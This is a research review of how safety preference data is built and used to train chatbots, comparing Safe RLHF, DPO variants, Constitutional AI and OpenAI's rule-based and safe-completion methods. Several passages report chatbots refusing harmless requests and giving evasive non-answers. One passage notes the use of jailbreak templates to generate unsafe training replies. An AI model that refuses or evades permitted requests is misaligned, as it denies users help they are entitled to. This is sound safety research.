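Researchers also still have to choose how much helpfulness to trade for harmlessness. When Pandit and colleagues set their penalty weight at 30, every reply fell within their safety limit, but many became much less helpful. When the weight varied between 3 and 10, many replies to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. Safe RLHF adjusts its weight automatically to meet a limit, but researchers set that limit.

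Defenders of separate scales can reasonably answer that an explicit limit is better than a balance hidden in the mix of labels. A developer can also change the limit without asking raters to judge the replies again. However, d = 3 means little to anyone outside the project, because it refers to an average harm score, not the share of replies that are harmful.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained chatbot will meet its limit on harm, and builds on the method to provide one. That guarantee is only as good as the cost model that measures harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the chatbot unchanged and applies the trade-off while the chatbot writes a reply. This could make the balance easier to adjust, but someone still has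 to choose it.

### A safe reply can still be useless

A non-answer passes a safety test as long as it contains nothing harmful. That is how so many of the unhelpful replies Chehbouni and colleagues found in BeaverTails could count as harmless. In Pandit and colleagues' experiment, the original version of Safe RLHF gave safe but unhelpful replies to about 5 per cent of prompts. The share rose to about 10 per cent when they used their new cost model but kept the adjustable penalty.

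Safe RLHF does give the chatbot an incentive to avoid non-answers. An explained refusal should beat a remark about popcorn on both scales, because it is more helpful and does more to discourage the harmful plan. If the chatbot sometimes writes explained refusals, training should make them more common. If it never does, training has none to reinforce, even with separate scores, and the popcorn remark is the best available reply within the limit.

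There is also evidence that Safe RLHF can make a chatbot too cautious. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, compared it with their own method and several others, all trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. They tested how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model refused factual questions it had no good reason to refuse. The Safe RLHF version refused 21.2 per cent of them, compared with 10.1 per cent for their method.

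People also ranked replies from four of the methods, on only 100 questions. Safe RLHF had the lowest win rate on helpfulness, at 32 per cent, but its win rate on harmlessness was 55 per cent, slightly above the new method's 52 per cent. When GPT-4o judged the replies instead, Safe RLHF was the second most helpful of five methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model but the least helpful on Mistral-7B.

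Separate labels may not be the main cause of these refusals, because Liang and colleagues used separate labels too. They trained different copies of a model to be more or less helpful and more or less harmless, then combined the resulting changes. The combined model refused 10.1 per cent of the questions when they used DPO, and 69.8 per cent when they used reinforcement learning, as Safe RLHF does. They suspect that reinforcement learning pushes the harmlessness score too far, which would make a chatbot evasive even if annotators had rated both qualities correctly.

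## Should pairs of two harmful replies be kept, relabelled or thrown away?

Whether to keep a pair of two harmful replies depends on what its label means. If raters picked the more helpful reply, developers who use DPO have good reason to throw the pair away. If raters picked the less harmful one, the label contains information about severity that a reward or cost model can use. Several recent methods discard such pairs anyway, mostly on theoretical grounds. None of the studies below compared training with and without these pairs while keeping everything else the same.

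### What DPO does with two harmful replies

DPO compares the chatbot with a frozen copy of itself from before training, called the reference model. For each pair, the loss is

loss = −ln σ(β × gap)

gap = ln(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))

Here π is the probability that the chatbot writes a given reply to the prompt, and π_ref is the reference model's probability of writing it. The function σ turns any number into a probability, as in the cost model, and β is a constant, often 0.1. The loss falls as the chosen reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

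Suppose a rater chose the vague cinema tip over the detailed one. Before training, the gap is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The table shows three ways to reduce the loss.

| Vague tip (chosen) | Detailed tip (rejected) | Gap | Loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as likely | No change | 1.39 | 0.63 |
| Twice as likely | Half as likely | 1.39 | 0.63 |
| Half as likely | One eighth as likely | 1.39 | 0.63 |

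The first and last outcomes have the same loss, even though the first makes the chatbot more harmful and the last makes it less harmful. The pair also provides no information about the explained refusal. If both tips become rarer, other replies must become more common, and these could be refusals or nonsense.

Each training step is meant to make the chosen reply more likely and the rejected reply less likely. In practice the chosen reply often becomes less likely too, probably because suppressing one reply also suppresses similar ones. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, saw a pronounced drop when they trained the open model Gemma-2 with DPO. This drop is a flaw when the chosen reply is good but welcome when it is harmful, though developers can't rely on it.

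A wide gap doesn't guarantee a safe chatbot either. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) split 20,000 pairs in half by how much better a model understood one reply than the other, as estimated from its word probabilities. Training on the half with the larger differences produced wider gaps but slightly less safe models.

### Imitation teaches the chosen reply directly

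Before DPO, some developers fine-tune the model to imitate the chosen replies, as Chehbouni and colleagues did in their audit. The loss for this step is simply

loss = −ln π(chosen)

When a model is fine-tuned only on the chosen replies, the loss doesn't include the rejected reply, so the model never learns that the chosen one was merely less harmful. Training can lower the loss only by making the chosen reply more likely, even when that reply is a vague tip on sneaking into a cinema.

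Developers train a model to imitate the chosen replies before DPO because DPO's theory assumes that the replies came from the reference model, and imitation brings that model closer to the data. Cherednichenko and Klypa call this an unconvincing fix. They instead trained their models to imitate a general collection of instructions and answers, which avoids copying harmful chosen replies.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *SafeDPO* that a model can remain unsafe after imitation. They fine-tuned a version of Alpaca-7B on a PKU-SafeRLHF dataset with about 27,000 training pairs. Five annotators then rated its replies to 100 test questions, and it scored only 0.43 out of 1 for safety. Alpaca-7B had already given harmful replies to about half the evaluation prompts in the Safe RLHF project, so imitation may have preserved the harmful behaviour rather than caused it.

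### Flipping and removing labels by vote

Yeh and colleagues designed a cleaning method for the HH dataset that needs no further human labels. It treats each pair as follows:

1. Count how many of eight reward models score the chosen reply higher.
2. If none of them does, swap the chosen and rejected replies.
3. If one to three of them do and the pair is from the harmless part, remove it.
4. Keep every other pair unchanged.

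The second step targets raters' mistakes, and the third targets pairs that the researchers' annotators had often called "both bad". The method keeps other disputed pairs to preserve differences of opinion. It swaps 8 per cent of the harmless pairs and removes 31 per cent. Across the whole dataset, it swaps about 7 per cent and removes about 8 per cent.

However, the reward models' votes are only a rough guide to harm. Yeh and colleagues' annotators also rejected both replies in many harmless pairs where four to seven reward models agreed with the label, and the method keeps those pairs. The HH audit found a harmful chosen reply in about 44 per cent of harmless pairs, a larger share than the method swaps and removes combined. Swapping doesn't help much when both replies are harmful, because the new chosen reply is harmful too.

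To test the method, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B with DPO, once on the original data and once on the cleaned data. GPT-4o compared the two models' replies to 100 prompts from the HH test data, and the model trained on cleaned data won or tied 77 per cent of the time. This was the best result of any cleaning method they tried, including ten alternatives. With three other training methods instead of DPO, the figure was 71 to 73 per cent.

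"Won or tied" is a generous measure, since two identical models would score 100 per cent. The new model's loss rate, 23 per cent, is more informative. With only 100 prompts, the margin of error is about eight points. The prompts also came from the whole HH dataset, so the result is only weak evidence about how the model handles harmful requests.

Yeh and colleagues also report that the new model predicted 83 per cent of preference labels correctly, compared with 72 per cent for the original model. But they tested each model on its own version of the test data. The cleaned version is easier because cleaning removes many disputed pairs and reverses labels that every reward model rejected.

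A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose the original model gets 72 of 100 test labels right.

| Test pairs | Number | Correct before cleaning | Correct after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped by the method | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Removed by the method | 8 | 3 | – |
| Unchanged | 85 | 68 | 68 |
| Total | 100 before, 92 after | 72 (72%) | 74 (80%) |

The model's accuracy rises by eight points although the model hasn't changed. A fair comparison would test both models on the same pairs, preferably with new human labels.

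### SafeDPO changed its rule for these pairs

SafeDPO, a method from LG AI Research, starts with pairs in which the chosen reply is the more helpful one. Each reply also has a safe or unsafe label. The published version of 2026 has three rules:

- If the chosen reply is safe, keep the pair.
- If the chosen reply is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, swap them.
- If both replies are unsafe, discard the pair.

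It then trains the chatbot with DPO. For pairs with one safe and one unsafe reply, it can also subtract a safety margin Δ from β × gap in the loss, so the gap in favour of the safe reply must be larger before the loss becomes small.

The first version of *SafeDPO* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) instead swapped the replies in a pair only if the chosen one was unsafe and the rejected one was safe, and left all other pairs unchanged. Pairs with two unsafe replies therefore stayed in order of helpfulness. On the cinema question, that would train the chatbot to prefer the detailed tip to the vague one.

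Both rules can be traced to the same idea, which is to subtract a penalty C from the reward of any unsafe reply. When both replies are unsafe, the penalties cancel out:

(helpfulness of A − C) − (helpfulness of B − C) = helpfulness of A − helpfulness of B

With any finite penalty, the more helpful of the two harmful replies still gets the higher reward. With an infinite penalty, both rewards are minus infinity, so the difference between them is undefined. The published version discards these pairs because an ideal chatbot would never give either reply. Neither approach gives a reason to prefer the vague tip, because a safe or unsafe label doesn't record severity.

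Both versions report that a cost model from the Safe RLHF project judged about 97 per cent of the trained chatbot's replies harmless, and that GPT-4 judged 100 per cent harmless. These results can't show what discarding the pairs achieved.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, use the same swaps and also drop pairs with two unsafe replies. They argue that once a chatbot almost never gives either reply, learning which is better doesn't help. That is reasonable for a finished chatbot, but a chatbot in training may still give both replies often. Cherednichenko and Klypa point out that DPO doesn't reduce a pair's influence just because both replies are rare. If the label rewards helpfulness, the pair would therefore keep pushing the chatbot towards the more useful harmful reply, which is another reason to discard it.

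### Preferring the less helpful harmful reply

Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, keep these pairs but reverse the helpfulness order. They rank replies by both safety and helpfulness, and the four cinema replies fit their ranking well:

1. Safe and helpful (the explained refusal)
2. Safe but unhelpful (the non-answer)
3. Harmful and unhelpful (the vague tip)
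4. Harmful and helpful (the detailed tip)

Once a reply is harmful, helpfulness counts against it. Their method gives each pair a target for how far the more helpful reply should gain on the less helpful one:

target = (1.5 × S(more helpful) − 0.5 × S(less helpful) − α) / τ

S is 1 for a safe reply and 0 for an unsafe one, τ is a positive constant, and α shifts all the targets. Training penalizes the squared difference between the actual gap and the target. A positive target favours the more helpful reply, and a negative target favours the less helpful one. The table shows the targets for three values of α, with τ set to 1.

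| More helpful reply | Less helpful reply | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| Safe | Safe | 1 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

When α is 0, the method is designed to keep the relative probability of two unsafe replies at its starting value. The ranking favours the less helpful reply, so α must be positive. But Zhang and colleagues recommend negative values, which would favour the detailed tip under the formula as printed. This is probably a sign error in the text, but anyone who uses the method should check it.

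The ranking also works only if the more helpful of two harmful replies does more harm. This is true of the two tips, but not always. A clear explanation of how to sneak into a cinema is more helpful than a muddled suggestion to threaten the usher, but the suggestion is more harmful. Labelling severity directly would avoid this problem.

Zhang and colleagues report that, with public data, their method made open models 15 per cent more harmless without making them less helpful. That figure is for the whole method, so readers can't tell from it how much the treatment of pairs of unsafe replies contributed.

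The methods therefore treat the same pair of harmful tips very differently.

| Method | Detailed tip and vague tip |
|---|---|
| DPO with helpfulness labels | Favours the detailed tip |
| DPO with harmlessness labels | Favours the vague tip |
| Yeh and colleagues' cleaning | Depends on the votes of eight reward models |
| SafeDPO, first version | Favours the detailed tip |
| SafeDPO, published version | Discards the pair |
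| BSO | Discards the pair |
| Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization | Favours the vague tip, if α is positive |

### A filter that kept one pair in nine

Kumar and colleagues took the strictest approach, keeping only pairs in which their AI judge labelled the chosen reply safe and the rejected one unsafe. Of 92,840 pairs, 10,931 (11.8 per cent) passed, with 6,962 coming from PKU-SafeRLHF and 3,969 from the HH dataset.

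The filter removed about 37,900 pairs in which both replies were unsafe, and another 1,000 or so in which only the chosen reply was unsafe. SafeDPO would have swapped the chosen and rejected replies in the second group, giving Kumar and colleagues almost 10 per cent more training data.

The remaining pairs were enough to make models much safer, even though none contained two harmful replies. Kumar and colleagues began with three open models whose safety training other developers had removed. On three sets of harmful requests, these models gave harmful replies 85 per cent of the time on average. After ordinary DPO on the filtered pairs, the average fell to 23.5 per cent, and none of the models refused more than about 2 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts. But the researchers used filtered data for every training method they compared, so they didn't test whether filtering helped.

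Unsafe replies cluster on the same prompts, so discarding pairs of two harmful replies may also remove the prompts on which a model most needs training. The model then has to learn how to respond to such prompts from other ones.

Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that having few training prompts on a topic makes a model more likely to give harmful replies about it. Malware, fraud and some other topics each made up less than 5 per cent of the filtered training prompts. Models trained with DPO gave harmful replies to 29.7 per cent of test prompts on those topics, compared with 16.5 per cent on better-covered topics. The filter may not be the reason those topics had so few prompts, and some topics may simply be harder.

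Zhao and colleagues warn that filtering can lose critical information, but they were discussing a filter for pairs that a model understands unevenly, not for pairs of two harmful replies. They still used only pairs with one safe and one unsafe reply for harmful requests, and kept the original preferences for ordinary ones.

### What these pairs can teach about severity

The best reason to keep a pair of harmful replies is that one may be much worse than the other. Suppose a chatbot never refuses a dangerous question, but gives a detailed plan 60 per cent of the time and a vague hint 40 per cent of the time. If the plan does 10 units of harm and the hint does 3, the average harm is 7.2. If training cuts the plan's share to 20 per cent and raises the hint's to 80 per cent, the average falls to 4.4.

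Every reply is still unsafe, so a test that only counts safe replies would show no improvement. Many of the studies above rely on such tests, which could make harmful pairs look less useful than they are.

Severity matters most when a reward model or cost model scores new replies during training, which is probably why Safe RLHF worked better with harm rankings than without them.

The argument is weaker for DPO, which learns from a fixed set of pairs and never scores new replies. If the data also include a refusal to the same request, pairing the refusal with the plan directly teaches the model to refuse. Pairing the hint with the plan adds little and may make the hint more likely.

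Severity labels also have to be accurate, but raters' choices between two unsafe replies are often noisy. A developer could keep only the pairs where raters saw a clear difference in harm, and label both replies in each of those pairs as unsafe.

### The closest comparisons

One alternative that Yeh and colleagues tested comes close to isolating the effect of removing pairs. It swapped the labels that all eight reward models rejected but removed nothing. Their full method made the same swaps and also removed the disputed harmless pairs. It had a higher win-or-tie rate, so removing those pairs may have helped. However, the removed group also contained useless replies and probable labelling mistakes, and the margin of error with 100 prompts is wide. The result doesn't justify their broader conclusion that excluding "both are bad" data improves training.

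In another partial comparison, Kim and colleagues trained several versions of the same model and tested them on XSTest's 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts, using GPT-5.1 to judge the replies.

| Training | Pairs with two unsafe replies | Refused harmless prompts | Safe replies to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels | Kept, more helpful reply chosen | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO, helpfulness labels, safe chosen replies only | Removed | 0.4% | 26.5% |
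| DPO, harmlessness labels | Kept, less harmful reply chosen | 4% | 81.5% |
| SafeDPO, published rule | Removed | 12.4% | 100% |

Removing every pair in which the chosen reply was unsafe raised the share of safe replies by 12 points. This filter removed both pairs of two unsafe replies and pairs in which raters had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, so it isn't clear which removal helped. The model trained on harmlessness labels did much better, even though its data still included pairs of two unsafe replies. This is probably because it could learn to prefer the safe reply from mixed pairs, which have one safe and one unsafe reply, whereas the filter deleted many of them. Swapping the labels on mixed pairs in which the unsafe reply was chosen therefore seems better than deleting those pairs.

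SafeDPO was the safest of the four but also refused the most harmless prompts. It relabels mixed pairs so that the safe reply is preferred, discards pairs with two unsafe replies and can add a safety margin, so we can't tell from the table which of these caused the result. Cherednichenko and Klypa also found high over-refusal with both ordinary DPO and SafeDPO, across models from several developers. Discarding pairs of harmful replies evidently doesn't prevent over-refusal.

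A better experiment would start with harmlessness labels and vary only whether pairs of two unsafe replies are included. One model would train on all the pairs, and another on the same number of examples without those pairs. The researchers would then need to measure both how many harmful replies each model still gave and how harmful they were.

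## Can written rules and better candidate replies avoid the choice?

Written rules and better candidate replies can avoid much of the choice. A written rule specifies which of two flawed replies the labeller, human or AI, should prefer. Better candidate replies make the rule less necessary because at least one is more likely to be acceptable. Developers who tried these approaches generally report safer or less evasive chatbots. But someone still has to write the rule, and developers disagree even about what a good refusal looks like.

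### Constitutional AI repairs the replies first

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* replaces people's harmlessness labels with a short list of written principles and improves the candidate replies before comparing them.

The first stage starts with a chatbot trained only to be helpful, which often goes along with harmful requests. The researchers gave it about 183,000 red-teaming prompts, roughly 42,500 written by people and the rest by a language model. After each reply, they instructed the chatbot to criticize and then rewrite its answer. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the chatbot recommends an app. In its critique, the chatbot says that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. It then rewrites the reply to advise against hacking for those reasons.

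The chatbot critiqued and revised its reply four times per prompt, each time using one of 16 principles drawn at random. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones changed less. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery shop, the first revision already suggested food banks and assistance programmes. A later critique was that the reply needed stronger condemnation, and the next was that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children. Many critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and large models produced almost equally harmless revisions without them.

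The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh language model on the revisions, along with helpful replies to ordinary requests. This model wrote the candidate replies for the second stage. It was more likely to produce two refusals with explanations when the old chatbot might have given two ways to hack the wifi.

In the second stage, the new model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt. Another language model chose between them using a randomly drawn principle, such as picking the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers combined these AI labels with about 135,000 human labels for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture, and used that reward model to train the chatbot.

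The AI judge had to choose A or B, but the researchers recorded the probability it gave each answer, so its labels could still reflect doubt. If the judge puts 52 per cent on one reply, the reward model learns a score gap of only 0.08 between the two. Using these probabilities worked much better than recording only the winner. When the judge reasoned step by step before answering, it became almost certain of every choice, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent. This limits the score gap learned from any label to ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. Without the limit, the chatbot learned to give more extreme replies.

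None of the 16 comparison principles mentions evasiveness, although three discourage preachy, accusatory or condescending replies. The resulting chatbots were still almost never evasive. Better candidate replies probably explain much of this, though the helpfulness labels may also have contributed.

### The test rewarded explanations too

Crowdworkers tested the chatbots by talking to two models at a time and picking the better reply at each turn. They made about 10,300 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,100 for harmlessness. Anthropic converted these choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players and are meaningful only relative to one another. The final chatbots scored significantly higher on harmlessness than chatbots trained on human harmlessness labels, with little loss of helpfulness. After the first stage alone, the model was still more harmful than the one trained on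 human labels.

Part of that gain comes from the test's tie-break, which favoured explanations over evasion when two replies were similarly harmless. Suppose two chatbots never say anything harmful, but only one explains its refusals. They should get equal scores if judged on harm alone. If the tie-break makes the chatbot that explains its refusals win 80 per cent of the time, that chatbot scores about 240 Elo points higher on "harmlessness" even though it is no less harmful.

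Anthropic acknowledges that the instruction probably lowered the scores of the chatbot trained on human harmlessness labels and raised those of the purely helpful one. The harmlessness labels had been collected without that instruction, and the chatbot trained on them became steadily less harmful on the automatic measure, as the new chatbots did. The comparison therefore shows that people preferred the new chatbots' replies to harmful requests, but it doesn't measure how much less harm those replies would do.

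The tie-break favors replies that engage with the question, which matters to users. When asked about the best career path for a woman, the older chatbot said it was unable to respond, while the new one discussed careers. But a reply that engages can still be poor. When a user asked whether Asians can be trusted, the new chatbot rejected the stereotype and then suggested that the user might seek therapy.

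### OpenAI's rules for scoring a refusal

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used much more specific rules. They had seen incomplete instructions cause a problem in one OpenAI experiment, where some annotators favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users elsewhere.

Their method first sorts requests by the kind of reply they should get: an answer, a brief refusal or, for self-harm, a more sympathetic refusal. A language model then answers yes-or-no questions about each reply. Does it apologize? Does it judge the user? Does it contain disallowed content? Does it make sense as a response? The probability of each "yes" becomes a feature φ, and each feature has a weight w:

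total reward = reward model's score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The reward model in this formula has learned only from helpfulness labels, so the rules have to supply the judgement about safety. To set the weights, the researchers generated four replies to each prompt. For a request that should be refused, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and a reply with the disallowed content. They then adjusted the weights to reduce

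loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of worse reply − total reward of better reply)

The loss is zero once the better reply scores at least one point higher than the worse one. Fitting so few weights takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

Mu and colleagues also tried a simpler version with weights set by hand, which shows how the rules rank bad replies to a request that should be refused.

| Kind of reply | Weight |
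|---|---|
| Ideal refusal | 1 |
| Acceptable refusal with flaws in style | 1/3 |
| Poor refusal, such as a judgemental one | −1/3 |
| Nonsense | −1/3 |
| Disallowed content | −1 |

The remark about popcorn therefore beats either cinema tip. The two tips get the same weight, so these rules don't favour the vague one.

Under Mu and colleagues' rules, the ideal refusal is only a short apology and a statement that the chatbot can't help. When a user asked how to make a bomb, the researchers classed "Sorry, but I can't help you with that" as ideal. They classed a longer refusal, which described the chatbot's role and offered other help, as bad and judgemental. By these rules, the explained refusal to the cinema question would lose to the kind of short refusal Anthropic had tried to eliminate. Mu and colleagues stress that their rules are a simplified example and not a real OpenAI policy.

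They compared three large models, with researchers from their own team judging the replies without knowing which model had written them.

| Safety training | Replies without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-trained model had the best combined score, which treats unsafe replies and needless refusals as equally important. A developer who considers unsafe replies much worse could reasonably prefer the model trained on human labels. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, an automatic check found disallowed content in about 4 per cent of replies from the rule-trained model and 0.2 per cent from the model trained on human labels.

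The human labels had initially produced a far more cautious chatbot, which refused every harmless request in the test. Annotators had supplied an ideal reply to every prompt, writing one themselves if necessary, so a lack of good candidates wasn't the cause. The chatbot was too cautious because only a third of the harmless prompts came with a bad example, so refusals appeared as good replies three times as often as they appeared as bad ones. This imbalance had its effect even though the safety data made up just 1 per cent of the reward model's training data. The researchers added a refusal marked as the worse reply to every harmless prompt and trained again, which produced the results in the table. So even when every comparison includes a good candidate, the data also have to show needless refusals losing.

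### Judging the reply instead of the request

By August 2025, OpenAI was training its chatbots to do more than refuse curtly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method it used for GPT-5. Earlier models had learned to decide from the request whether to answer fully or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 model gave a full answer when a user asked it to calculate the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a firework material from 25 metres, but refused when the request for the same details began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

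Safe-completion training teaches a model to choose among a direct answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal with a short reason and alternatives. During reinforcement learning, two reward models score each reply from 0 to 1, and the final reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

A reply gets a safety score of 0 if it severely or definitely violates OpenAI's policy, 1 if it fully complies, and a score in between if the violation is borderline. It can earn its helpfulness score directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by giving a well-reasoned refusal and useful alternatives. The table shows the formula's results for the cinema question, using made-up scores, and adds a curt refusal.

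| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed tip | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vague tip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Non-answer | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Curt refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Explained refusal | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The explained refusal wins easily. Without it, the vague tip comes first, ahead of the curt refusal, and the detailed tip ties with the remark about popcorn. Multiplying the scores prevents helpfulness from making up for severe harm, but a mildly harmful reply can still outscore a safe but useless one. The method therefore works best when the model can already write a good refusal, which is presumably why OpenAI first trains the model on examples of all three kinds of reply.

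OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing. The old policy required the chatbot to refuse any request that too closely resembled one for criminal advice. The new test is whether the reply would make harm materially easier. A broad overview of how thieves steal cars is now acceptable, but detailed instructions aren't, and the chatbot still refuses users who state a clear intent to cause harm. The vague cinema tip might be acceptable under the new policy, in which case a pair of replies that were both bad under the old policy would now include an acceptable one.

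Yuan and colleagues treat needless refusal as a problem, since blocking anything that resembles dangerous biology would also block many legitimate questions from students and researchers. They say Anthropic's February 2025 report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet described a similar preference for replies that follow its policy and are also more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move in safety research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method is more conservative, improving only what a refusal offers without changing which requests the model refuses.

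To isolate the effect of the new training, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, two models that differ in many other ways. People judged the replies to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
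|---|---|---|
| Test model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Test model, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

These reviewers rated the safety of each reply separately, chose the more helpful reply, and then chose the one that better balanced safety and helpfulness. They also favoured safe-completion in that last comparison.

An AI grader measured a larger gain in helpfulness. Among safe replies to malicious requests, safe-completion raised the average score by more than one point on a four-point scale. But a curt refusal scores 1 on that scale, safety information 2 and concrete alternatives 3, so much of the gain comes from replacing curt refusals with explained ones.

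The new method also made the remaining failures less serious. In the comparison of the two test models, safe-completion training cut the share of replies that people rated clearly unsafe by a third. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the AI grader rated 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe replies moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

### Building pairs around a good reply

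Developers can also decide in advance which kinds of reply to compare. Nvidia does this for *Nemotron 3 Nano*, pairing safe replies with unsafe ones on harmful prompts, and direct answers with needless refusals on safe prompts.

To get safe replies to harmful prompts, the developers add instructions to the prompt. For a prompt about self-harm, for example, they tell the model to encourage the use of a suicide helpline. They get unsafe replies by using jailbreak templates, or by asking a model directly and keeping the replies that a safety classifier flags. Another set of templates produces needless refusals, which were too rare in OpenAI's first batch of human labels. After filtering, the developers randomly pick one chosen and one rejected reply for each prompt.

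Nvidia combines these pairs with ordinary preference data to train a reward model that generates written reasoning before scoring replies. The model gives each reply a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, so two bad replies can both score 1. It then ranks the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

But the ranking has no midpoint, and when two scores are equal, Nvidia uses the ranking to separate them:

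first score = first score + (3.5 − ranking)

second score = second score + (ranking − 3.5)

Suppose the detailed and vague tips both score 1, and the model ranks the pair 5, in favour of the vague tip. The detailed tip drops to −0.5 and the vague tip rises to 2.5. With a ranking of 6, the vague tip would reach 3.5, more than an acceptable reply that scored 3 in a comparison without a tie. Averaging each reply's score over two comparisons reduces this effect, but a bad reply can still gain from being compared with a worse one.

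Another approach is to draw many replies from the chatbot and look for a good one. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) draw 50 replies to each prompt and score them with the reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. Among the safe replies, they choose the one with the lowest value of reward × cost. Safe replies have negative costs, so the lowest product belongs to a reply that is both helpful and clearly safe. They use the most harmful reply as the rejected one. The made-up scores used earlier to explain Safe RLHF show how this works.

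| Reply | Reward | Cost | Reward × cost | Role in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed tip | 3 | 2 | Not calculated | Rejected |
| Vague tip | 2 | 1 | Not calculated | Unused |
| Explained refusal | 1 | −2 | −2 | Chosen |
| Non-answer | 0 | −1 | 0 | Unused |

If a chatbot gives an acceptable reply one time in five, the chance that all 50 candidate replies are bad is about 1 in 70,000, but at one time in fifty it rises to 36 per cent. Zhang and colleagues skip any prompt with no safe candidate, so their method, like other filters, can leave out the hardest prompts.

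One reason given for avoiding terse refusals is that chatbots lose them easily in later training. About half of one Llama model's replies to harmful prompts began with the words "I cannot provide information". In experiments, models learned a fixed refusal much as they learned an unrelated fixed sentence, and later training on harmless data easily overwrote it. Replies that explained what was wrong with the particular request lasted better.

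The researchers trained three models with DPO, using either their selected pairs or the original PKU-SafeRLHF pairs. They measured the share of harmful replies after this training and again after further training on ordinary instructions.

| Model | Original pairs | Selected pairs | Original pairs, after further training | Selected pairs, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.1% | 0.2% | 75.4% | 71.3% |
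| Alpaca | 66.3% | 58.1% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Vicuna | 7.6% | 3.5% | 48.5% | 45.8% |

After further training, the selected pairs led to fewer harmful replies than the original pairs in all three models, but the difference was only two to four points, and every model had lost much of its safety. Choosing informative replies may not explain the whole gain, because the selected replies also came from the model being trained, while the original ones came from Alpaca. The selection also depends on the Safe RLHF cost model. If the cost model mistakes refusals that include an explanation for unsafe replies, as Pandit and colleagues found on their own prompts, the method could discard the replies it is meant to select.

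### Whoever writes the rules sets the balance

Lyu and Rahmani rank verdicts on replies from best to worst: helpful answer, justified refusal, partial answer, unjustified refusal, harmful answer. Under their rules, the remark about popcorn would probably count as a partial answer, since it neither refuses nor gives useful information. If two replies get the same verdict, the pair gets no label. The table compares their rules with the other written rules on the cinema question.

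| Rule | Detailed tip or vague tip | Detailed tip or non-answer | Curt refusal or explained refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional AI*, test instruction | Vague tip | Non-answer | Explained refusal |
| Rule-based rewards, hand-set weights | Tie | Non-answer | Curt refusal |
| Lyu and Rahmani | No label | Non-answer | No label |
| Safe-completion, made-up scores above | Vague tip | Tie | Explained refusal |

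Written rules let a few developers make decisions that used to depend on many raters, and critics can fairly object to that. Anthropic's researchers admit that they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and say that a wider group should develop future versions. But they argue that developers can't avoid choosing principles, and that leaving them unstated only hides them. That seems right, since anyone can read OpenAI's example rules and object that they penalize explanations, but nobody could work out the balance between harmlessness and helpfulness by reading tens of thousands of preference labels.

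### AI judges add their own habits

Two ways of applying the same rules can give different verdicts. Lyu and Rahmani compared their rule-based verdicts with those the same language model gave directly after reading short descriptions of the rules. The two methods disagreed on 93 (21 per cent) of the 443 pairs for which both picked a winner.

The model's caution also affected its classifications. On 200 prompts that people had also labelled, it failed to fill in the required form eight times, and refused or offered support instead. All eight were harmful prompts about self-harm. It also classified 43 prompts as requests for step-by-step instructions when the human verdict was that they weren't, and never made the opposite mistake. Under these rules, that error can cause a good answer on a sensitive topic to be labelled harmful, or a needless refusal to be labelled justified.

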